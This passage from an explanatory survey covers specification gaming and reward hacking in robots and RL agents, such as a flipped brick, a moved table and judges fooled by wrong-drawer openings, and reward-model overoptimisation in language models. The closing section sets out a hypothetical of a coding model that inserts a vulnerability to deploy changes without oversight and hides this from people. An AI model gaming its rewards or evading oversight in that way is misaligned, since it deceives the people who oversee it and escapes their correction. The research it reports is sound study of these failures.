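If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.04, the typical error in θ is at most 0.2. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the limit falls to 0.1. The condition helps because a small change to a graph with one peak moves the peak only slightly, while a small change to a graph with two similar peaks can make the lower peak the higher one. The theorem guarantees only that the limit falls as the model improves, so a particular improvement could still make the inferred reward slightly worse.

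Ordinary behaviour can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues construct a task on a nine-square grid where going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Dragan said that log-concavity is "probably" not true of people, "but almost".

The experiments were more encouraging. In one, 10 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's location, so their crashes would mislead it if it treated the players as experts. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players and mixed it into the robot's human model in increasing proportions. The error in the inferred location fell as the proportion rose. This is a favourable test because the researchers already had the program that the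 robot was trying to model, which an engineer with a new user would not have.

### Robots that ask about what the teaching left out

With a better model of the person teaching it, a robot can also detect where the teaching is weak. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with the example of someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at various distances. A robot using a standard method would infer that the laptop doesn't matter, but the person may have been unable to attend to everything at once.

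Their robot gives each feature its own β, so it can model a person as careful about the cup's tilt but careless about its distance to the laptop. It looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the tilt stays between 1 and 3 degrees while the distance to the laptop ranges from 12 to 48 cm, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. To judge whether a feature varies widely, the robot compares its variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about the feature. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from them, it gives the most weight to the feature it asked about.

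Twelve people tested the idea on a real robot arm. Each gave three new demonstrations per task under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The score is scaled from 0 to 1 over the range of possible rewards.

| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
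| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The improvement is small, and much of it came from the extra weight on the named feature. Without that weight, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weight in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation was still useful, because without it the robot would have no basis for assuming which feature people were attending to. However, the explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find it.

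Later in 2026 the same researchers replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves it uncertain mainly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those. In simulation, this robot scored 13.0% higher after five questions than one using the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions about carrying a utensil near a stove and a person.

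Another 12 people answered 10 questions per task. Both the new starting point and an explanation of what to look at improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study, where people had moved the arm by hand. In simulations with one neglected feature, however, scores rose over the first few explained questions and then fell, because answers to questions about that feature alone contained no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

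These robots can only ask about features on their list, and they may learn a rule that is too narrow. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that a robot taught to keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted liquids kept away from electronics. Their robot uses a language model instead of asking questions. The model compares the demonstrations with ordinary paths, writes down the likely intent and uses it to match new objects to familiar ones. In simulated tests with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names.

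### From simulated robots to language models

Comparisons suit language because people can often recognise a good summary without being able to define one. OpenAI applied the 2017 method to text with few changes. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a language model wrote several summaries, people chose the better of two, and the researchers used a reward model trained on those choices to improve the language model. They hired a few contractors at a flat rate instead of using an online crowd, to get more careful judgements. They also collected comparisons in separate batches, so the reward model stayed fixed while a language model trained against it. This is simpler to run, but it loses the continuous correction that had mattered in Pong.

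The approach, which researchers had developed partly on simulated robots, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to a summary of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, it later helped to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

The weaknesses carried over as well. A reader who hasn't seen the original article may prefer a fluent summary with a false claim to a clumsy but accurate one, much as the evaluators preferred the hovering hand. In the abstract for a talk, *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan writes that the reward models of large pretrained models fail to capture what people value because they pick up other patterns that are easier to learn and because they misinterpret human feedback. White lines can help someone judge the depth of a scene, but no equally simple aid exists for judging whether a long answer is true.

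## Robots that work and still game their rewards, 2017 to 2026

From about 2017, researchers used deep reinforcement learning to train robot arms for tasks that combine several skills, such as picking up a brick and fitting it onto another. Some of these arms learned to exploit mistakes in their rewards before they learned the task. These failures were obvious on video and simple to fix. By 2026, neural networks were scoring robots from camera images, and researchers had recorded training runs in which robots completed the task more often and also exploited the score more often.

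### A flipped brick, a moved table and a fooled classifier

The flipped Lego block comes from a simulated arm that Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained to stack one Duplo brick on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds per attempt, divided into 150 steps. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, it learned nothing, because random movement almost never stacks a brick. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for partial progress:

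| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers near the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick in the gripper and approaching the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They note that the brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. But in one version the program measured height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Measuring from a better point removes the exploit. This famous incident takes up only part of a sentence in the paper, in a list of problems that came up while designing the reward.

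The published reward gives four times as much per step for stacking as for grasping. If the faulty version had similar proportions, an arm that could stack reliably would have earned more by stacking than by flipping the brick. The flipping may therefore have resulted as much from weak search as from a bad reward, as with the arm that parks its gripper beside a cube.

The same list includes an arm that did not stack its brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose the arm is holding the brick over its target with 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, so holding on earns 50. If stacking takes 20 unrewarded steps and then earns 1 per step, a successful attempt earns 80, and a failed one earns nothing. Trying earns more on average only if the arm succeeds more than 62.5% of the time, so an arm that would succeed in half its attempts earns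 more by holding on to the brick.

Popov and colleagues also removed the need for intermediate rewards. They started each attempt at a point along the path of an already successful policy, so the arm often began close to success. The arm then learned to stack the bricks with only a reward of 1 for stacking them, in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots.

In 2018, another simulated arm was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table. It moved the table instead, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits a bug report by Chopra. Farama's *Push*, the documentation for the task, describes a gripper locked shut, so the arm can't pick up the block and can only push it. The reward depends only on whether the block is at the target.

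The training method may have encouraged this. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* explains hindsight experience replay, which treats the result of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. If the arm bumps the table and the block shifts by 10 cm, the method records the bump as a successful way to move a block 10 cm. A designer could fix the table to the simulated floor, or measure the target's position from a corner of the table so that moving the table gains nothing.

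In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a camera image whether the task is complete. The user provides pictures of success, and the network learns to distinguish them from other pictures. In one task, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found an unusual arm position in which the object was not on the marker, but the classifier still gave a success probability of 1.0 because it had not been trained on that kind of failure.

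Singh and colleagues repaired the classifier by having the robot show the user some of the images the classifier rated highest and ask whether each was a success. The classifier rates images of an exploit highly, so the user soon sees them and labels them failures. On three tasks with a real arm, the robot succeeded 0% of the time with the unrepaired classifier and 100% of the time with the repaired method. As with the endless rally in Pong, feedback during training corrected a mistake that feedback given beforehand could not have covered.

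### Walking robots and their many penalties

A walking robot has to follow commands without falling, shaking itself apart or wasting energy, so its reward usually has many weighted terms. A widely used example is legged_gym, training code that Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA released in 2021. Its standard settings reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and for taking long steps. They penalise bouncing, tilting, strong motor torques, sudden changes in motor commands, and hitting things with its legs.

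The speed term is

exp(−e²/0.25)

where e is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1. If the command is 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still has an error of 0.5 and earns e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If walking at the right speed costs more than 0.63 in penalties, standing still is the better policy. The designer can reduce the penalties, which permits rougher walking, or make the speed term stricter. With 0.1 in place of 0.25, standing still earns only 0.08, but a beginner that is far from the right speed then gets almost no guidance.

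The code guards against several exploits. If penalties make the total reward negative at every time step, a robot can improve its score by falling over at once, because the fall ends the run. The standard settings therefore raise negative totals to zero. The robot receives the reward for long steps only when a foot lands, so it earns nothing by holding a leg in the air. This reward also applies only when the robot has a command to move, because otherwise a robot told to stand still could earn it by marching on the spot.

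Designers who find a new exploit usually add another condition, penalty or weight. They then have to check that the change hasn't spoiled something else, as Crusher's engineers did with bushes and thickets. They can also change the simulator, for example by varying friction from run to run. This blocks exploits that depend on one friction value and helps prepare the robot for real floors.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor without the ball ever touching the ground. The list also includes a physical robot, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, though the only evidence is a social media post. The Roomba's owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

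### Driving rewards and the double line

Reasonable people disagree more about what a self-driving car should prioritize than about whether a Roomba should reverse into furniture. Researchers often make choices about a car's priorities by accident in the reward functions they publish. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions from research on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

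One check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a trip, −10 for a collision and 0 for staying parked. If it collides on a fraction p of trips, driving has an average reward of

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

This is positive whenever p is below 1/11, so even a car that crashes on one trip in 12 scores higher by driving than by staying parked. To make driving worthwhile only for a car that crashes less than once in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 100,000. Knox and colleagues compared the risks implied by published rewards with human crash rates. Under the rewards they could test, driving was still worthwhile at crash rates far above those of human drivers.

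Researchers had a practical reason to choose small crash penalties. A learner that crashes constantly would respond to an enormous penalty by staying parked, and would never learn to drive. A small penalty helps it through this stage but is the wrong objective for a competent car on a public road, so someone has to revise the reward as the car improves.

Dragan's question about when a car may cross a double line has no such technical answer. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car loses 1 point per second of waiting and w points for crossing the line. It crosses when it expects to wait more than w seconds. Everyone who watched the video of the flipped brick agreed about what should have happened, but a late passenger, an oncoming cyclist and a police officer would each choose a different w. Watching human drivers would show how often people break the rule, but not whether a company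 should sell a car that breaks it.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models offered a way to reduce the work of writing rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task, and had it write reward functions as programs. The system generated 16 at a time and trained a policy with each one. It then gave the model a report on how each reward term had changed during training and asked for improved versions. After five rounds, it kept the best. These rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

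To choose the best reward, however, Eureka needs a separate measure of success written by a person, such as forward speed for a walking robot. If that measure has a flaw, comparing 80 policies and keeping the highest scorer makes it more likely that the chosen policy exploits the flaw. The method therefore helps most with tasks where success is easy to measure but hard to learn from, such as stacking bricks. It doesn't determine what w should be at the double line.

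### Imitation and the need for a reward

Many of the most capable robot arms of the 2020s were first trained without a reward function. People operated the arm by remote control, and a neural network learned to predict their movements from camera images, often with a written instruction. One reason for this preference, according to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), is that collecting demonstrations is usually simpler than specifying a reward.

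Imitation also leaves much less room for specification gaming. Training adjusts the network to match recorded actions rather than searching for new behaviour that scores highly. People demonstrating how to stack a brick don't flip it over to raise its bottom face, so the network has no such movement to copy. But it also copies the demonstrator's bad habits and can fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

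Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Reward Models* that imitation can also reach a plateau on tasks that need precision or many steps in sequence. Engineers can improve a robot trained this way by letting it practise with reinforcement learning, but then it needs a reward again. Asking a person to score every attempt is slow, so many researchers use vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text, to monitor the robot and evaluate its work.

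These judges often learn from proxies too. Wu and colleagues took videos of successful tasks and labelled each frame by its position in time, so a frame 70% of the way through counts as 70% progress. This saves a lot of labelling, but the labelled progress keeps rising even when someone pauses halfway. Their model's estimate was within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the same model before this training. Robots that used these rough scores still improved on the imitation baseline in simulation and on four real tasks.

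Gumbsch and colleagues used a vision-language model to reward a simulated arm for fitting a nut onto a peg. The model often classified the task as complete when the arm had only picked up the nut. As training continued, the arm earned more reward but never completed the task.

Their repair uses a few demonstrations to improve the judge's instructions before the robot starts practising. A second model proposes new wording, and the program tests how well the judge then labels clips of the demonstrations. To discourage false successes, it scores each wording by

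(share of failures recognised) + 0.01 × (share of successes recognised)

This score has a loophole too. Wording that makes the judge answer "no" to everything scores 1.00, which beats the 0.99 for wording that recognises every success and 98% of failures. Gumbsch and colleagues noticed that the search could get stuck on the useless wording, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the highest-scoring result. A perfect judge scores 1.01, so this works if at least one search gets close enough to perfection.

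### RoboReward's scores from one to five

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a large collection of robot videos for training and testing such judges. A judge takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most existing robot videos show successes, so they are poor material for learning to recognise failure. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos and by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot deserves a score of 1 if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They trained two judges of their own on about 45,000 examples and tested 22 models on a further 2,831 that people had checked.

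The larger of their two judges, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of any model. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind designed for robotics, by 0.91. All the general models in the test dated from 2025 or earlier. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller judge without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

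They then used the judges to train a real arm by reinforcement learning. Each run started from the same imitation policy and lasted 6,000 steps.

| Source of the reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large. The arm, its starting skill and the learning algorithm were the same in every row, so much of the apparent clumsiness in the second row came from the reward.

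Lee and colleagues examined some of Gemini's scoring mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When they asked it to describe the video, it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling, which had not happened. It gave another attempt 2 out of 5 although the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the toy was hovering above the towel, a mistake about depth much like the one people made with the simulated hand in front of the camera. Lee and colleagues don't show that the arm learned to cause these errors, but a robot trained on such scores could learn to repeat whatever earned the false 5.

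### Opening the wrong drawer

An average error can hide mistakes that matter greatly when training a robot. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested what robots learn from visual judges. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The arm started with an imitation policy that opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer further open. Most other attempts achieved little.

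Luo and colleagues trained this policy with several rewards, in three to five runs of 5,040 attempts each. One reward came from Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight video frames, and another came from RoboReward 8B. For comparison, they used the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Reward during training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
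|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both judges would have satisfied an engineer who checked only the success rate. In the usual account of reward hacking, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward eventually falls. Here, the proxy reward, the true reward and the use of the exploit all rose.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm, in 120 trials for each reward. Training with Robometer raised the arm's success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but also raised the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. After training with the simulator's record, the arm succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%.

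Robometer also looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures almost nothing happens, so they are easy to score low. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The robot's ordinary failures made a poor objective look good, as they had to people watching robots in earlier decades.

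Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that also penalises the robot for moving far from its initial behaviour. The best policy under such training gives each possible attempt τ the probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the initial policy, r is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both should increase.

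By a rough calculation, the remaining attempts must average about 0.18 to bring the overall figure to 0.32. Suppose every attempt scores exactly the average for its kind, and 1/β is 2.

| Outcome | Before | Score | exp(2 × score) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failures | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

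The real Robometer runs ended at about 27% and 25%. The judge scores the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but this difference has little effect while training still has many ordinary failures to replace. If wrong-drawer attempts also receive the highest individual scores, stronger optimisation eventually replaces successes with wrong-drawer attempts. Luo and colleagues saw success fall this way in a smaller experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the arm.

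The judges seem to recognise the action without identifying the object. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward 8B gave attempts on the right and wrong drawers the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, although its training included thousands of videos with deliberately mismatched instructions. Luo and colleagues suggest training judges on failures in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

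### Checking and repairing a judge before training

An engineer can use the formula before training starts because it needs only the robot's initial attempts. The engineer records a few hundred attempts, labels them, scores them with the judge, and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace.

Luo and colleagues tried this on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions. They predicted that training would go wrong in one of three arrangements, where the decoy was in the favoured position. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two it fell to zero, and success rose to 88% and 84%. Across both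 tasks, the check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction before training.

The repair removes credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the images and shows them to the judge. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if the robot did nothing. With this change, Robometer training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

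This repair depends on a simulator that can put objects back. A policy can learn in simulation and then run on a real arm, as in these experiments, but a robot that practises in somebody's kitchen has no simulator to reset the objects. The engineer also has to anticipate the mistake. Restoring the other drawers does not stop a robot from opening the right drawer and breaking its handle.

### Is competence still the main limit?

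Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, thinks robots face a more basic obstacle, the lack of touch data. In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people at work. People constantly rely on the hand's roughly 17,000 light-touch sensors to handle objects, and video doesn't record what those sensors detect. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare those signals, but that nobody has an equivalent for touch. If he is right, better objectives will not help much until robots have a sense of touch.

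Several results from 2026 fit his view. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial arm that learned from 245 demonstrations to put a small cube into a container. It succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, and the successful trials averaged 39 seconds. The most common specific fault was failing to centre the gripper over the cube. In the drawer experiment, the best policies opened the right drawer on the physical arm in only one trial in five. A home robot with either success rate would be useless, whatever its objective.

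These are modest laboratory systems, but in November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π*0.6 model could make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry in real homes. The model learned from demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice, and the practice roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. It used simple grippers, so robots can do a good deal of useful work without hands like ours. This doesn't refute Brooks's claim about human-like dexterity, since folding a shirt takes much less dexterity than threading a needle.

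Competence and objectives are also harder to separate than he suggests. In the RoboReward experiment, the same arm, with no added sensors, moved the toy onto the towel in 10% of trials after training with one judge and 75% after training with a person's scores. A better reward can make an arm competent at a task it is already physically able to do.

A robot can also game its reward before it is competent. Luo and colleagues' arm at first opened the correct drawer in about one in six attempts, and training made it better at opening both the correct drawer and the wrong one. Brooks may well be right about what keeps robots out of most homes, but engineers who wait for robots to become dexterous before checking their objectives will by then have trained many of them to do the wrong thing.

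## General agents and the effect of stronger optimisation, 2022 to 2026

The robots and agents described so far differ in task, reward and decade, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of stronger optimisation. A cleaner test keeps a flawed reward fixed and changes only the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran this test in four simulators and found that stronger agents often, but not always, scored lower on the intended reward.

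### Nine flawed rewards

The simulators covered highway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for them. Some gave the right factors the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured speed on only part of the road. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and then scored the agents on the intended reward.

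They made agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulator. Larger agents generally earned more proxy reward, but the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Intended reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
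| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
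| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Fall, but not sudden |

The clearest case is the proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a highway at 30 m/s and a self-driving car is waiting to join from a ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 27 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 keep going at 30 m/s and the average over all 21 is about 28.6 m/s. Smaller agents merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and left its passengers stuck. Stopping a car is easier than merging, so the smaller agents probably could have used this exploit but didn't find it.

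The COVID-19 and insulin cases are weaker evidence, because many mayors might prefer the larger agent's restrictions and many patients would prefer the larger agent's treatment. The larger COVID-19 agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse by the intended reward because Pan and colleagues also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see signs of infection. In the insulin case, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. The intended reward was the patient's total cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units.

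Pan and colleagues also strengthened agents in other ways. When they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, the intended reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had not lowered it with this kind of flaw. In the traffic experiment, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the intended reward. In the COVID-19 experiment, more testing for infections gave the agent better information but lowered the intended reward slightly. The proxy reward did not clearly rise in either of these last two experiments. "Stronger optimisation" is therefore a loose description of what changed, because the agents had more options or information but did not become better at maximising their objective.

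In one case, more capable agents scored higher on both rewards. The Riverraid agents penalised for shooting flew more skilfully as their networks grew, shot less, survived longer and collected points for the checkpoints they passed. Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, which let them survive without playing.

An engineer who tests only small agents may get no warning of a sudden fall in the intended reward with larger ones. The proxy and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, including some with gaming, so a high correlation on ordinary behaviour isn't much reassurance. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. One detector, which used the average difference in actions, scored a randomly chosen bad policy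 as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 89% of the time in a traffic bottleneck, but only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, for the stopped car on the ramp.

### The curve for learned rewards

Language models made it easier to measure how gaming changes with the amount of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people's real preferences. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

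They measured how far optimisation had moved a language model from its starting point by the KL divergence between the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates their curve for reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5:

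| Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.07 |
| 15 | −1.25 |

The best-of-N block-lifting example shows the same pattern, but Gao and colleagues fitted it to experiments. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from that model but did not measurably improve the gold score.

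The size of the language model mattered much less than it had for Pan and colleagues' agents. Larger models started with better scores and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar across sizes, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily optimise its reward harder.

The 2024 paper found that the curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Weaker models can therefore game an objective too, though perhaps in cruder ways.

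### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on a set of examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, proves that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. For any error threshold above zero, a reward model can meet the threshold on some data distributions and still produce a policy that performs badly.

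Suppose a reward model scores every kind of answer correctly except one, which it overrates by 5 points. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the examples in the data, the average error is only 0.0005 points. A language model optimised to score well on the reward model may then give that kind of answer every time, which raises the average error to 5 points.

A low enough average error does give a guarantee, but how low it must be depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. If there are 1,000 kinds of answer and all are equally common in the data, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of at most 1 point on any one kind. A language model can write far more distinct answers than any dataset could contain, so the required error would be too small to achieve.

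*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical viewpoint, concludes that accuracy on unseen comparisons isn't enough. Optimisation changes the language model's answers, and the new ones may be rare or absent in the original data. The visual judge that could not tell the right drawer from the wrong one had looked accurate for a similar reason.

One fix is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers that have become more likely. An answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 10% counts ten times as much. The method significantly improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. It can't reweight answers that appear in none of the comparisons, so those require new judgements,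 which Christiano and colleagues collected during training.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how quickly a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy can improve much more slowly with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one if the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy currently produces. Suppose there are ten possible answers. One reward model ranks all 45 pairs correctly, but its scores run only from 0.500 to 0.509. Another gives the best answer a far higher score than the rest and ranks the other nine in reverse. It gets only 9 pairs right, but the policy soon learns to give the best answer. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would fix this case. It would not be enough if the scores clearly separated terrible answers from decent ones but barely differed among the decent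 ones.

### From a house of cards to a code change

By 2024, Dragan's worry about objectives had changed. Nine years earlier, she had feared that a cleaning robot would not know to spare a house of cards, but language models made that part easy. If someone describes the situation to Google's Gemini model, it can tell that the person probably cares about the cards.

Her new worry was that this knowledge is "not the optimization target we give it". Developers still train models on rewards inferred from human feedback. A model may therefore predict that people would object to an action and take it anyway, because training has rewarded actions like it.

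Her main example is a model that writes code. People give it good feedback when its changes are deployed. Some changes have subtle faults that the reviewers miss, so the reward model learns to reward deployed changes, whether or not they do what people want. Later, developers use the coding model for AI research, temporarily giving it more permissions so that it can run experiments, and they stop checking every change. The model can now get the most changes deployed by inserting a vulnerability that will let it deploy more without oversight.

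Suppose reviewers approve 8 changes a day, and the vulnerability would allow 1,000 a day, starting the day after the model inserts it. On a one-day task, the model gains nothing by inserting it. Over 30 days, the vulnerability allows 29,000 deployments, compared with 240 under review. Even if engineers had a 99% chance of finding it and shutting the model down before it deployed anything, the average would be 290, still more than 240. In training, where tasks are short and reviewers check every change, a model that pursues deployments could look exactly like one that pursues useful code.

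Dragan accepts the common objection that a model clever enough to plan this would understand that nobody wants it, but she thinks this makes the problem worse. A model that knows people would object can keep earning reward only by hiding what it does or stopping them from interfering, whereas one that believed people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide them, so people would notice and correct it. Her argument assumes that developers also train models to ask for oversight of important decisions.

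Another objection is that a model may not be able to work out the best action in a situation unlike its training. Dragan considers this objection crucial because she expects large risks only once models can pursue goals coherently in new situations. She suggests that a model might acquire this ability by learning to predict what people do, because people plan. Reinforcement learning would then only need to direct an existing ability to plan towards the wrong goal. In 2024 this was a hypothesis, and her coding example was also hypothetical.

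If the model has learned what people want, developers could use its answers as the objective. Dragan finds this promising, but the models of the time were not consistent enough. In her example, someone asks the model whether it would be acceptable to make people merely think they are happy if real improvements were too costly. The model answered no when it had to explain its answer, but yes when it had to give only a yes or no.

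Human feedback can also reward bad behaviour. If a restaurant is full, a model could break into the booking system and put the user's name on somebody else's reservation. A user who sees only the reservation will approve, much as evaluators approved of the simulated hand in front of the object. A model may also learn from ordinary tasks that a little persuasion is good without learning that a lot of it is bad. Dragan recommends that models stay uncertain about such untested cases, which is the idea behind inverse reward design. She adds that uncertainty won't correct feedback that is wrong in the same way every time.

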